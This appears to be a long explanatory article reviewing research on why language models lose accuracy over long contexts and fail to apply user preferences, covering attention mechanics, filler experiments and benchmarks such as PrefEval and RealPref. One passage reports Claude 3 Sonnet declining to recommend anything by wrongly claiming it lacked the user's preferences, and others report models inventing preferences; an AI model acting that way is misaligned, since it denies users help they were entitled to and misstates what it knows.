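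The researchers tested the idea by training two models from scratch on a trillion tokens each, one in pieces of up to 2,048 tokens and the other in pieces of up to 4,096. At regular intervals during training, they hid four numbers in a text and recorded the longest input in which the model could find two of them. The model trained on longer pieces reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But the two models performed nearly the same when the researchers compared them by how often a given distance between tokens had appeared in their training data. Both could handle 1,280 tokens once that distance had appeared about 100 billion times. How often a distance appears in training seems to matter more than the maximum length of the pieces, though this evidence comes from two models of 1.3 billion parameters.

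In a second experiment, An and colleagues changed how trained models encode position, without retraining them. They replaced the encodings of the longest distances between tokens with those of shorter distances, which had appeared more often in training. In a window of 128,000 tokens, for example, a remark 100,000 tokens back gets the encoding for a distance of about 56,000, while the nearest text keeps its true distances. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, the average score of Llama 3.1 70B rose by 15 points to 81.7%, and that of Qwen2 72B rose by 31 points to 84.6%. Llama 3.1 8B gained only three points. Since the texts and their lengths stayed the same, a large part of the two bigger models' loss of accuracy must have come from how they handled position.

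### Why the two ends might do better

The rarity of long distances between tokens in training would explain why some models do worse with information at the beginning of a long context. An and colleagues found this weakness in Llama 3.1 8B, which missed planted numbers mostly when they were more than 90,000 tokens back. But the rarity of long distances can't explain the U-shaped accuracy curve of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was most accurate when the relevant information was at the beginning.

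One explanation for models' strong performance on material at the beginning of the input is causal masking, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Suppose an input has three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it. After one layer, the second token is half made of the first, and the third token is an equal mix of all three. The second layer combines these mixtures, so 61% of the third token's content now comes from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this advantage for early tokens grows with depth.

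Two other features favour the end of the context. Position encodings can favour nearby tokens, and each layer adds a token's previous content back to the result, which helps preserve the latest tokens' influence. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) combines these effects with causal masking and often obtains a U-shaped curve. Across 30 model-dataset combinations, its predictions of each input token's influence on the output were much closer to the measured values than those of two simpler methods. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the U shape even in untrained GPT-2 and Qwen2 models, with or without rotary encoding.

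An untrained model cannot answer questions, so its U-shaped curve measures influence, not accuracy. The curve shows a starting bias that training may strengthen or largely overcome. Claude 1.3's nearly flat scores on the Wikipedia passages suggest that a trained model can almost overcome this bias, at least across 3,000 tokens.

Heavy attention to the very first token may also contribute to the loss. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that models learn to do this to avoid mixing tokens together too much. A head with nothing useful to fetch can put its weight there instead of on other tokens. This works because the first token passes on very little. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the content a head takes from it is much smaller in magnitude than the content of other tokens.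 So attending to the first token doesn't obviously help a model remember a diet the user mentioned in the opening message.

Another account attributes the loss to the training tasks. *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* (2025) reports that training on tasks that required recall from anywhere in a text improved recall of the beginning, while training on tasks that mostly required recent items improved recall of the end. Training on both produced the U-shaped pattern. The two accounts are compatible, because training could exaggerate a bias that the architecture already has. Neither has been tested on the leading models of late 2026, because their developers don't release what such a test would need.

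### When the user changes their mind

Psychologists use the term proactive interference for older memories that disrupt recall of newer ones. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested language models for it by giving them a stream of updates that repeatedly changed each item's value, then asking for the latest value. With few updates, the models were usually right, and their errors were values from just before the last one. As updates increased, the errors shifted to much older values and eventually to values that had never appeared. *Learning to Forget* (2026) found that instructions to ignore the earlier values helped only marginally.

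*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models tested, older values disrupted recall of newer ones more than the reverse. Studies of people usually find the opposite. More than 97% of the models' wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty.

Suppose a user writes "I don't eat meat" in four chats in the spring, and in September writes "I'm eating meat again". The first four statements were true at the time, but for a restaurant request in October they are rivals to the fifth. If all five score equally, the newest gets a weight of 0.19 and the four old ones share 0.77 (the last row of the table above). The formula has no term for whether a statement is still true. A head can favour recent text through the position encoding, or the model can learn to recognize the word "again", but the old statements stay in the sum as long as they are in the input.

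The experiments measure recall errors well. Attention is a plausible explanation for these errors, but counting wrong answers does not test it. The experiments are also harder than ordinary use because they change the same value many times, while few people change their diet dozens of times. They are easier in one respect, because each update states the new value outright and the latest one is always correct. In ordinary use, someone who orders a steak in September may have given up vegetarianism or may be buying dinner for a friend.

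### Why hints should be harder than statements

The theory gives several reasons to expect more trouble with implicit preferences, but these are mostly inferences from the mechanism, not measurements of it.

A request for a restaurant near the station shares no words with a complaint about a steak that sat in the stomach all night. Attention compares learned lists of numbers, not spellings, so it can connect the two, but the score will probably be lower than for "I don't eat meat". The drop in accuracy on NoLiMa, where question and fact share no key words, fits this. If the hint's gap to neutral text were 9 instead of 12 (an invented figure), the formula would give these weights:

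| Evidence | 4,000 neutral tokens | 32,000 | One million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement, gap of 12 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Hint, gap of 9 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

In a short chat, an implicit hint gets only moderately less attention weight than an explicit statement. At 32,000 tokens, the hint has lost most of its attention, while the statement keeps most of its weight. On this account, a longer history should hurt implicit preferences sooner than explicit ones. The prediction could fail if training has taught a model to give complaints about food a high attention score whenever restaurants come up.

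The model also has to combine scattered hints, and causal masking restricts where it can do so. A token never attends to later ones, so when the model processes the steak complaint from March, it cannot use the burger from April. The March tokens therefore represent a complaint about one meal, not part of a pattern. The model has to connect the steak, the burger and the curry at some later token, and the request may be the first point where that connection is relevant. An explicit statement such as "I don't eat meat" avoids this step because it already contains the conclusion. If a model detects each of three hints 80% of the time, independently of the others, it detects all three only about half the time.

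Training may be the larger obstacle. Developers train assistants to produce replies that people or other models rate highly. A rater who looks mainly at the request will be satisfied with three well-reviewed steakhouses near the station, even if the list ignores something the user complained about in March. The model then gets no practice in checking earlier messages. This is conjecture for the leading assistants, since their developers don't publish the training data. PrefEval supports it indirectly. A reminder was enough to make Gemini 1.5 Pro follow most restaurant preferences in short chats, and training on examples helped Mistral 7B. Both results suggest that the models were able to follow preferences but didn't do so routinely.

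Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which might make up for a missing habit. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how much this can help. The model uses the same attention when it generates reasoning tokens, so the attention weight each token places on the evidence limits how much of that evidence it can pick up. In the paper's tests, small Qwen3 models had to find a bug in a code repository or an error in a bank's transaction log. Reasoning helped with short inputs but hardly at all with long ones.

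The model can get around this limit only if an early reasoning token produces a query that the evidence matches well. If the model writes "Does this user have any dietary needs?" before it looks for restaurants, the next tokens produce queries for remarks about diet, and "I don't eat meat" should score high. The half-eaten burger would probably still score lower, and the model would have to write a better question, such as "Which meals has this user complained about?"

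## Experiments that separate length from what comes with it

If long inputs cause errors only because they contain more competing statements, an app can prevent those errors by removing contradictory and outdated remarks and keeping the rest. If length itself causes errors, even irrelevant small talk lowers accuracy, and the app should send the model as little text as possible. Researchers still disagree about which explanation is right, mainly because it is hard to lengthen a text without changing anything else.

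### Blank and hidden filler

The most direct demonstration that length itself reduces accuracy comes from Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems that models can often solve into evidence and a question, then put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. The problems came from tests of school maths (GSM8K), exam knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval), plus a made-up task in which the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them.

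The filler was essays, whitespace or masked tokens. Masked tokens are hidden from attention but still count toward position numbers. The model therefore attends to the same tokens as in the short version, but the question sits up to 30,000 positions farther from the evidence. Because masked tokens add nothing to the softmax denominator, neither dilution nor competition can explain an error with masked filler.

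Two small open models lost accuracy with every kind of filler. These are the losses at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Score without filler | Essays | Whitespace | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, adding variables | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 |
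| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 |
| Mistral 7B, adding variables | 68.0% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 70.6% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 |
| Mistral 7B, exam questions | 54.1% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 |
| Mistral 7B, programming | 34.8% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 |

The scores without filler are from the essay experiment. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and Mistral's maths score without filler ranged from 64% to 71% across the experiments, so differences of a few points mean little. Most of the losses are much bigger.

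To check that the models could still find the evidence, the researchers told them in a separate prompt to copy the evidence and the question word for word. Any difference counted as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama copied 97% of the exam questions perfectly, as many as without filler, yet it answered far fewer of them correctly. Mistral copied 99% of the variable lists, but its accuracy at adding three of the variables fell to 2%. But at the same length, Llama's copying score fell by 17 points on the variable lists and Mistral's by 29 points on the exam questions, so the "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title describes only the best cases.

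This check has another gap. A model asked to copy the evidence must look for it, but a model asked to solve a problem might not, much as Gemini 1.5 Pro followed preferences after a reminder and ignored them otherwise. One published example is more convincing because the model finds the evidence and fails to solve the problem in the same reply. The problem sets x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and asks for x3. After 25,000 spaces, the model listed all of this correctly and wrote that x2 equals 100, but then concluded that it could not work out x3 because it had no value for x2.

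Du and colleagues also moved the whitespace to the front, so that the evidence was next to the question however long the input was. Llama's drop in accuracy on adding variables shrank from 48 points to 20, which means that much of the original drop came from the distance between the evidence and the question. But 30,000 tokens of leading whitespace still lowered accuracy by 7 to 20 points across the two models and four tasks.

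The larger commercial models held up better, though the researchers tested them only with whitespace and did not measure their copying. GPT-4o lost 7 points on maths and at most about 3 on any other task. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on maths and lost at most 4 elsewhere. The exception was a Claude Sonnet model, whose score on exam questions fell from 82% to 15%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model was probably failing to give a usable answer rather than reasoning badly. The paper also lists identical scores for this model on two tasks at every length, which looks like a transcription error, so its Claude results deserve little weight.

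Du and colleagues' remedy uses two prompts. In response to the first, the model copies out the relevant evidence. The second contains only that copy and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's maths score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on the document questions in RULER. The method depends on copying the right passages, and Du and colleagues report that it made the small open models worse on RULER. A request for a restaurant would pose the same difficulty, because the model would have to recognize the half-eaten burger as evidence before copying it.

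### The reply: rivals do the damage

In November 2026, Liu answered with a hidden-fact test in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. A sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" is placed at a random depth in the text, and the model must fill in the river's code. Each comparison keeps the total length and the sentence's position fixed and changes only the surrounding text, which is either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made of similar sentences that give codes for nouns drawn at random from a list of 51.

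Neutral text barely reduced accuracy. Four of the five small open models stayed between 97% and 100% correct up to about 4,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 96% or higher up to 32,000 tokens. When similar sentences replaced the neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Most of that damage came from sentences that gave the river itself a different code. Liu counted these sentences. The table below shows the probability Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at 2,048 tokens, converted from the average losses, as a share of the probability it gave that code in a short text. The last column shows what the share would be if the model divided its probability evenly among all the river's codes.

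| Rival codes for the river | Measured share | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 11% | 33% |
| 3 | 8% | 25% |
| 4 | 7% | 20% |
| 5 | 4% | 17% |
| 6 or more | 3% | 14% or less |

The even split matters because nothing in the text marks 4821 as the true code, so once a second code for the river appears, even a careful person could only guess. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 rival codes on average. Picking one of the river's codes at random would be right about 2% of the time, and the model did better than that. The measured shares are still lower than an even split, but they come from averaged logarithms, so confident wrong guesses lower them sharply. Liu's headline loss therefore partly reflects ambiguity in the text rather than bad reading.

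Similar sentences about other nouns, which a reader can easily rule out, barely affected accuracy, which was 97% to 100% across the five models in texts without a rival code for the river. These sentences are closer to a remark about what the user's brother eats. Liu could test them separately only in short texts, because every text of 4,096 tokens or more also contained at least one rival code. Yi-34B's trouble with other magic-number sentences suggests that near-copies can lower accuracy in longer texts.

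Liu's attention measurements fit the theory of competition. Across 126,473 trials, the share of attention that remained on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the length explained 2% to 8%. The trials ran only from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which limited how much variance length could explain, but the gap was about as wide from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens on two of the models. Qwen2.5-1.5B was unaffected until the share of attention on the evidence fell to about 0.35, and then its performance dropped steeply, so moderate dilution may do no harm. Liu measured attention without changing it, so these results don't show that the loss of attention causes the errors it predicts.

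In the reply's masking experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell by 46 points when neutral filler was masked (hidden from the model), but did not fall when the same filler was left visible. Liu attributes the drop to the long run of empty positions that masking leaves, which models never encounter in training. If so, Du and colleagues' masked condition measured how models react to that gap rather than to a long text.

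Whitespace turned out to be a poor stand-in for ordinary text as well. Liu gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the MMLU exam questions with about 4,000 tokens of various fillers:

| Filler | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Whitespace | 36.0% |

This doesn't refute the original finding. Du and colleagues also used essays as filler, which are neither blank nor hidden, and Llama still lost 24 points on the exam questions. Liu reports no results for exam questions with visible filler beyond 4,000 tokens. Liu also reproduced the masking loss on two other models, at 11 to 18 points. Apart from the exam questions, all of Liu's results come from one artificial lookup task and models of at most 3 billion parameters. Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning and claims only that competition is the main cause of errors in retrieval.

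### Rivals that a careful reader can rule out

Other researchers kept the question answerable and still found that similar text reduces accuracy at a fixed length. Gao and colleagues filled 128,000-token inputs with passages that lacked the answer and varied how many of them were on the question's topic. On one set of questions, the first 10% of on-topic passages caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total accuracy loss. *MUDDLE* (2026) found the same pattern in GPT-5 mini, a more recent model, though the effect was small. Documents on the same topic lowered accuracy more than unrelated documents of equal length, which had almost no effect. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026), replacing the strongest competing passages with weaker ones recovered some of the lost answers while the number of passages stayed the same. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention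 Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 at about 20,000 tokens depended on how easily the model could confuse the other records with the right one.

In one contrary result, Gao and colleagues found that most of the gain from filtering their inputs came from shortening the text, not from removing on-topic passages. Removing those passages helped substantially only when almost none were left. An app that deletes half of the contradictory remarks in a user's history may therefore gain little.

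Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that short, selected inputs work better, although it published its code. One experiment planted the fact that the best writing tip from a college classmate was to write every week. The rival statements gave the best tip from a professor, the worst tip from the classmate, or a tip the writer no longer believed in. Adding one rival statement lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the drop grew with input length. Claude models tended to decline to answer when unsure, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

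Chroma also shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. All 18 models did better with the shuffled text than with coherent essays of the same length. Nobody has a good explanation for this, but it suggests that accuracy depends on more than the number of tokens.

### Whole histories and selected excerpts

The comparison most relevant to an assistant with memory uses artificial chat histories from the LongMemEval test. Chroma asked models 306 questions about these histories, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the excerpts. In one case, the user asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomato saplings. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the chats did not give the dates. Models that reasoned before answering did better on both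 versions, but the gap remained.

The full history adds length, competing statements and the need to search all at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them lowers accuracy. It shows how much accuracy would improve if the relevant passages were selected perfectly. The excerpts came from labels that marked those passages, and no retrieval system has such labels for a real user.

Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, ran a cleaner comparison on newer models, using BABILong's questions about who went to which room. Arjmandi cut each input to a quarter of its length in two ways, by removing only filler and by removing the middle of the text regardless of its content.

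| Model | Full text | Filler removed | Middle removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% | 30.8% |

Removing filler helped the two weaker models and made no clear difference to the two stronger ones. The inputs were at most 32,000 tokens long and some were much shorter, so the average could partly hide a loss at the longest lengths. The last column shows the risk for any app that shortens a conversation without checking what it removes. GPT-5.5 coped well with the filler, but it could not answer questions about facts that had been removed.

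*GraphNIAH* (2026) reports results from October for still longer inputs. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% whether the input had 200,000 or 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60% over the same range. Neither change was statistically significant, but the test was too small to confirm even an 11-point fall, so the results are weak evidence that length made no difference.

### Position, length and filler varied independently

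Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, put a school maths problem from GSM8K in the middle or at the end of inputs of 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. They surrounded the problem with other maths problems with worked solutions, other problems without solutions, or neutral prose from Wikipedia and the news. They call the method Context Rot Evaluation. They tested 50 problems for each combination, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

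When the problem came last, length barely affected accuracy. With 64,000 tokens of worked solutions before it, the five older models scored between 90% and 98%, compared with 92% to 100% without filler. One of them was Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the size of the small models that did badly in Du and colleagues' experiments.

Moving the problem to the middle changed the picture. These are the scores at about 64,000 tokens, with the problem at the end and then in the middle:

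| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered problems | Neutral prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% → 0% | 92% → 4% | 90% → 58% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% → 8% | 98% → 4% | 98% → 100% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | 100% → 68% | 84% → 30% | – |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% → 56% | 82% → 34% | 86% → 72% |
| GLM-5.1 (newer) | 96% → 98% | 100% → 50% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% → 98% | 98% → 76% | 98% → 96% |
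| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | 100% → 96% | 100% → 82% | – |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% → 92% | 96% → 60% | 98% → 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | 94% → 96% | 98% → 64% | – |

Three of the four newer models lost little or no accuracy when the context contained worked solutions, but all four still lost accuracy when it contained unanswered problems. Neutral prose did not hurt the accuracy of three of the five models tested with it, even when the problem was in the middle, but it clearly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's.

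The wrong answers suggest that the models were often solving the wrong problem. Among the older models, 76% of errors matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Zhang and colleagues concede that, when the filler consists of unanswered questions, the loss may come from confusion between similar questions rather than from position. When they added a second copy of the problem at the end of 8,000-token inputs, all nine models came within 4 points of their normal score for a problem at the end.

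In an ordinary chat the user's request comes last, so a person asking for a restaurant will rarely face the worst of these conditions. But the remark about meat sits in the middle, and this experiment didn't separate a request from the evidence it depends on.

### More text or more work

Some tasks become harder with length because there is more to do. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models batches of simple items and asked for a total, such as how many of the film reviews in a batch were positive. They used only items that every model had judged correctly when given that item alone. The models did well on small batches, but at 2,000 items every model gave the right total less than 20% of the time.

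To test length separately, Chen and colleagues padded each item with meaningless sentences, raising the average item from about 136 tokens to 326. Success rates barely changed. Across all the unpadded batches, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with total length. Among batches with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero. The padding was about as easy to ignore as filler can be, because it repeated the same few sentences between labels marking it as irrelevant. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of padding with ordinary conversation.

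The collapse also doesn't require the model to become less accurate on each item as the batch grows. A total is usually wrong if one item is wrong. A model that judges each item correctly 99.9% of the time, whatever the length, would get all of them right in 82% of batches of 200, 37% of batches of 1,000 and 14% of batches of 2,000. The same arithmetic applies to an assistant asked to count every meat dish a user mentioned in a year. Inferring that the user avoids meat tolerates more errors, since missing one complaint out of ten may not change the conclusion.

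Users would get little warning. In a version of the test that also required an answer for each item, some models left items out, and only 27 of the 171 incomplete replies suggested working in smaller batches.

In Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, the work comes in steps that depend on one another, such as keeping several account balances up to date or making a series of edits to a short string. If a model gets each step right with probability r, it gets H steps right with probability r^H. At 95% per step, that is 44% after 16 steps. Mittal tested nine models, mostly from 2024, with up to 32 steps and three ways of presenting the same operations:

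| Presentation | Slope per doubling of steps | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| One instruction per turn, full history kept | −0.44 | 0.64 |
| One instruction per turn, history shortened | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| All instructions in a single prompt | −0.40 | 0.67 |

The slope is the change in the logarithm of the odds. Shortening the history made the decline steeper, though it should have made it gentler if long contexts were the cause. The models also did best with the full history at every number of steps.

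Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline and that length does not. The claim about steps is well supported, but the experiment does not rule out an effect of length. Shortening the history also removed some of the model's own earlier work, and that loss could easily outweigh any benefit of a shorter input. Mittal did not run the direct test, which would have been to add irrelevant text while keeping the steps the same. *ProgramDistill* (2026) offers some independent support for the claim about steps. Coding agents' scores fell as tasks required more dependent repairs, even among runs with prompts of similar length.

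### What each comparison held fixed

| Study | Held fixed | Changed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Evidence and question | Amount and kind of filler | Blank and hidden filler don't behave like ordinary text |
| Liu | Length and position of the evidence | Surrounding text | Small models, one lookup task, ambiguous rivals |
| Chroma, chat histories | Question | Length, rivals and searching together | Cannot separate the three |
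| Arjmandi | Evidence and question | Amount of ordinary filler | BABILong inputs of at most 32,000 tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two of position, length and filler type | The third | Newer models not tested with neutral prose |
| Chen and colleagues | Number of items | Padding per item | Padding very easy to ignore |
| Mittal | Number of steps | How much history remained | Shortening also removed useful work |

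The best-supported conclusion is that similar or contradictory text lowers accuracy more than the same amount of unrelated text. This holds for small and large models, and for questions that have a clear answer. The claim that length is harmless holds only for simple lookups in neutral text, and even there OLMo-2-1B lost some accuracy at 2,048 tokens.

It is still plausible that length alone hurts accuracy in small models that have to reason about what they find. The evidence is much weaker for the strongest models. GPT-4o scored a few points lower with added whitespace in 2025, and ordinary filler made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 in 2026. None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

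For the user who wrote "I don't eat meat" months ago, a long discussion of camping stoves would therefore probably cause fewer mistakes about their diet than a few later remarks about other people's dinners, or a decision to start eating meat again. None of these experiments tested whether a model would take the diet into account without being reminded.

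## Preference tests with simulated users

To test whether a model uses a preference unprompted, researchers need a user whose preferences they know for certain, so they usually invent one. A language model writes a preference, some conversations that reveal it, and a later request where it matters. The researchers place those conversations among unrelated chats, then repeat the request with more unrelated chats or vaguer hints about the preference, and count how often the reply suits the user. This approach is limited because invented users are usually more consistent than real ones.

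### Lost within five turns

PrefEval, which Zhao and colleagues published in February 2025, was the first large test of this kind. It has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a request, on 20 everyday topics. Each preference comes in three forms, one explicit and two that the researchers call implicit, making 3,000 pairs in total. The researchers chose requests that a model will probably answer in a way that violates the preference if it ignores it, so few good replies are due to luck. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks for travel tips for New Orleans, where any standard list of attractions includes plenty of jazz.

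The models, which date from 2024 or slightly earlier, followed an explicit preference about 80% of the time when the request came almost immediately after it. After five turns on other subjects the rate was below 30%, and between 30 and 300 turns it fell close to zero for every model in the main comparison. Five turns are about 1,500 tokens, and models of that generation could find planted facts in much longer texts. The models could probably still have found the remark about jazz, but they no longer treated it as relevant once the subject had changed.

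The effect of a reminder supports this reading for short chats. On restaurant questions after ten turns, a reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 7% to 45%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1-preview gained more, and both ended above 90%. After 300 turns, Claude scored 2% with or without the reminder.

Prompting also changed the kind of mistake. Without help, most failures at ten turns were recommendations that didn't take the user's preference into account. With a reminder or a more elaborate prompt, these became rarer, but some models stated the right preference and then recommended something that went against it, or made up a preference the user never expressed. Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to recommend anything on the grounds that it had no information about the user's tastes. A user might find that more annoying than a bad suggestion, since the information was in the conversation.

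Zhao and colleagues tried three other prompting methods: having the model criticize and revise its own draft, showing it examples of replies that followed a preference, and retrieval. Retrieval put the five past exchanges most similar to the request into the prompt, and it worked best for most models. In the multiple-choice version, with about 3,000 tokens between the preference and the request, six models picked the right option 80% to 97% of the time with retrieval and 42% to 74% without help. The best model's accuracy with retrieval fell from 97% to 78% when the gap grew to 103,000 tokens, perhaps because the five exchanges had to be chosen from a larger number.

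Self-criticism sometimes lowered accuracy. With only about 200 tokens between the preference and the question, the six models scored 85% to 95% without help and 73% to 91% when they criticized their own answers. A model that had failed to find the preference tended to invent one during the critique and switch to a different option.

Training helped more than prompting did. Mistral 7B first wrote replies with a reminder and was then trained on them to give such replies without one. The training covered 80% of the topics, and the model beat retrieval on the rest. It also did much better in 70-turn conversations when its training examples had ten turns of filler rather than fewer.

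### One preference in four forms

PrefEval's implicit forms are close to plain statements, while RealPref covers a wider range. *Towards Realistic Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RealPref in March 2026 and tested five models. A later revision added two models, significance tests and some repeated runs. GPT-4.1 wrote the data, which cover 100 users. Each user has a life history, ten preferences and three further preferences that a model could infer from those ten, for a total of 1,300 preferences.

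One of the users is a makeup artist who finds gym routines monotonous and would rather do something spontaneous, such as dancing at community events. The four forms of expression work like this (the first two are illustrations, and the last two follow the published dialogues):

1. In a direct statement, she tells the assistant in a single message that she avoids gym routines and would rather dance.
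2. In a mention in passing, she starts with another everyday subject and states the same preference a few messages later.
3. In a hint by tone, she asks how to recharge after a long day with clients. When the assistant suggests a dance class, among other things, she welcomes the idea and wonders how people can face a treadmill every day.
4. In scattered experiences, she first asks for help starting a fitness routine, since people keep praising gym workouts and she gets bored easily. In a later session she reports that she joined a flash mob on a whim and had more fun than at any gym.

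At the end of the history, the simulated user asks for ways to stay active in her free time. In the open-ended version, the model writes its own suggestions. In the multiple-choice version, it chooses among community dance events, group classes at a gym, a structured home workout and a weightlifting schedule. The dance events stand out because the other three options are routines. In the true-or-false version, the model judges only one of the four options.

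The judge rates how well a reply aligns with the preference on a scale of 1 to 5. For this user, a reply that suggests only gym routines gets a 1, one that includes a gym routine among other ideas gets a 2, and one without any gets at least a 4. Typical general advice (walk more, join a gym, try a dance class) would therefore get a 2.

Under RealPref's rules, no single session in the fourth form should reveal the preference, but the flash mob session nearly does. RealPref's hints are therefore fairly strong, and results on them may overstate how well a model would handle a user whose complaints are rarer or more ambiguous.

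Guo and colleagues set the length by adding chats that reveal nothing about the user:

| Setting | Filler among the user's own chats | Filler after the last of them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | none | none | 2K tokens |
| Normal | 35K | none | 37K |
| Long | 70K | none | 72K |
| Very Long | 140K | none | 142K |
| Extended | 35K | 105K | 142K |
| Extreme | 35K | 210K | 247K |

### Which models lost accuracy

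For open-ended replies, Guo and colleagues plotted the average marks and tested which differences were statistically significant. They compared the four forms at 37,000 tokens without a reminder. In this table, "yes" means that all three of the judge's marks (for awareness, alignment and general quality) were significantly lower for the less direct form:

| Model | Direct statement → any other form | Mention in passing → either kind of hint | Tone → experiences |
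|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | yes | yes | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | yes | no | no |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-235B | no | no | no |

The paper describes the GPT-5 models as declining significantly from the first form to the fourth, but the drop from the third to the fourth is not significant for either model, so combining several sessions was not measurably harder than reading a hint in one. Gemini and DeepSeek did clearly better only when the user stated the preference directly. They did about as badly with a preference mentioned in passing as with one the user never stated.

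The length comparison used only scattered experiences:

| Model | 2K → 37K | 37K → 72K | 72K → 142K | Same 142K, with most filler moved to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Qwen3-235B | yes | no | no | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | no | no | no | no |

In the last column, which compares the Very Long and Extended settings, the GPT-5 models did worse even though moving the filler also brought the hints closer together, which should have made them easier to combine. Distance from the request may therefore hurt performance more than the comparison suggests.

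GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had much higher marks than the other original models at 37,000 tokens. The others rarely used the preference in the first place, and a reply that never mentions it gets the lowest possible mark for awareness, however long the history, so their marks had little room to fall. The results therefore don't show that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite copes with long histories better than GPT-5. A model can also get a "no" in the tables despite a real decline, because the criterion requires general quality to fall too, and a reply can be detailed and useful while ignoring the user's tastes. A "yes" may reflect only a small decline, since even a small difference can be statistically significant with 1,000 questions in each setting.

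The true-or-false questions give a rough idea of how much the filler lowers accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was right 95.2% of the time when it saw only the conversations that contained the scattered experiences. With a 37,000-token history around such conversations, GPT-5 mini scored 81.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 67.9%, where guessing would give 50%. These scores come from different models, and the last two come from a 30% sample of the questions, but GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are larger than Flash-Lite and would be expected to do better.

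Those two scores come from the repeated runs and varied by half a point or less. This small variation partly answers the objection that RealPref's results come from single runs, but the repetitions covered only two models at the 37,000-token setting. The results for longer histories still come from one run each.

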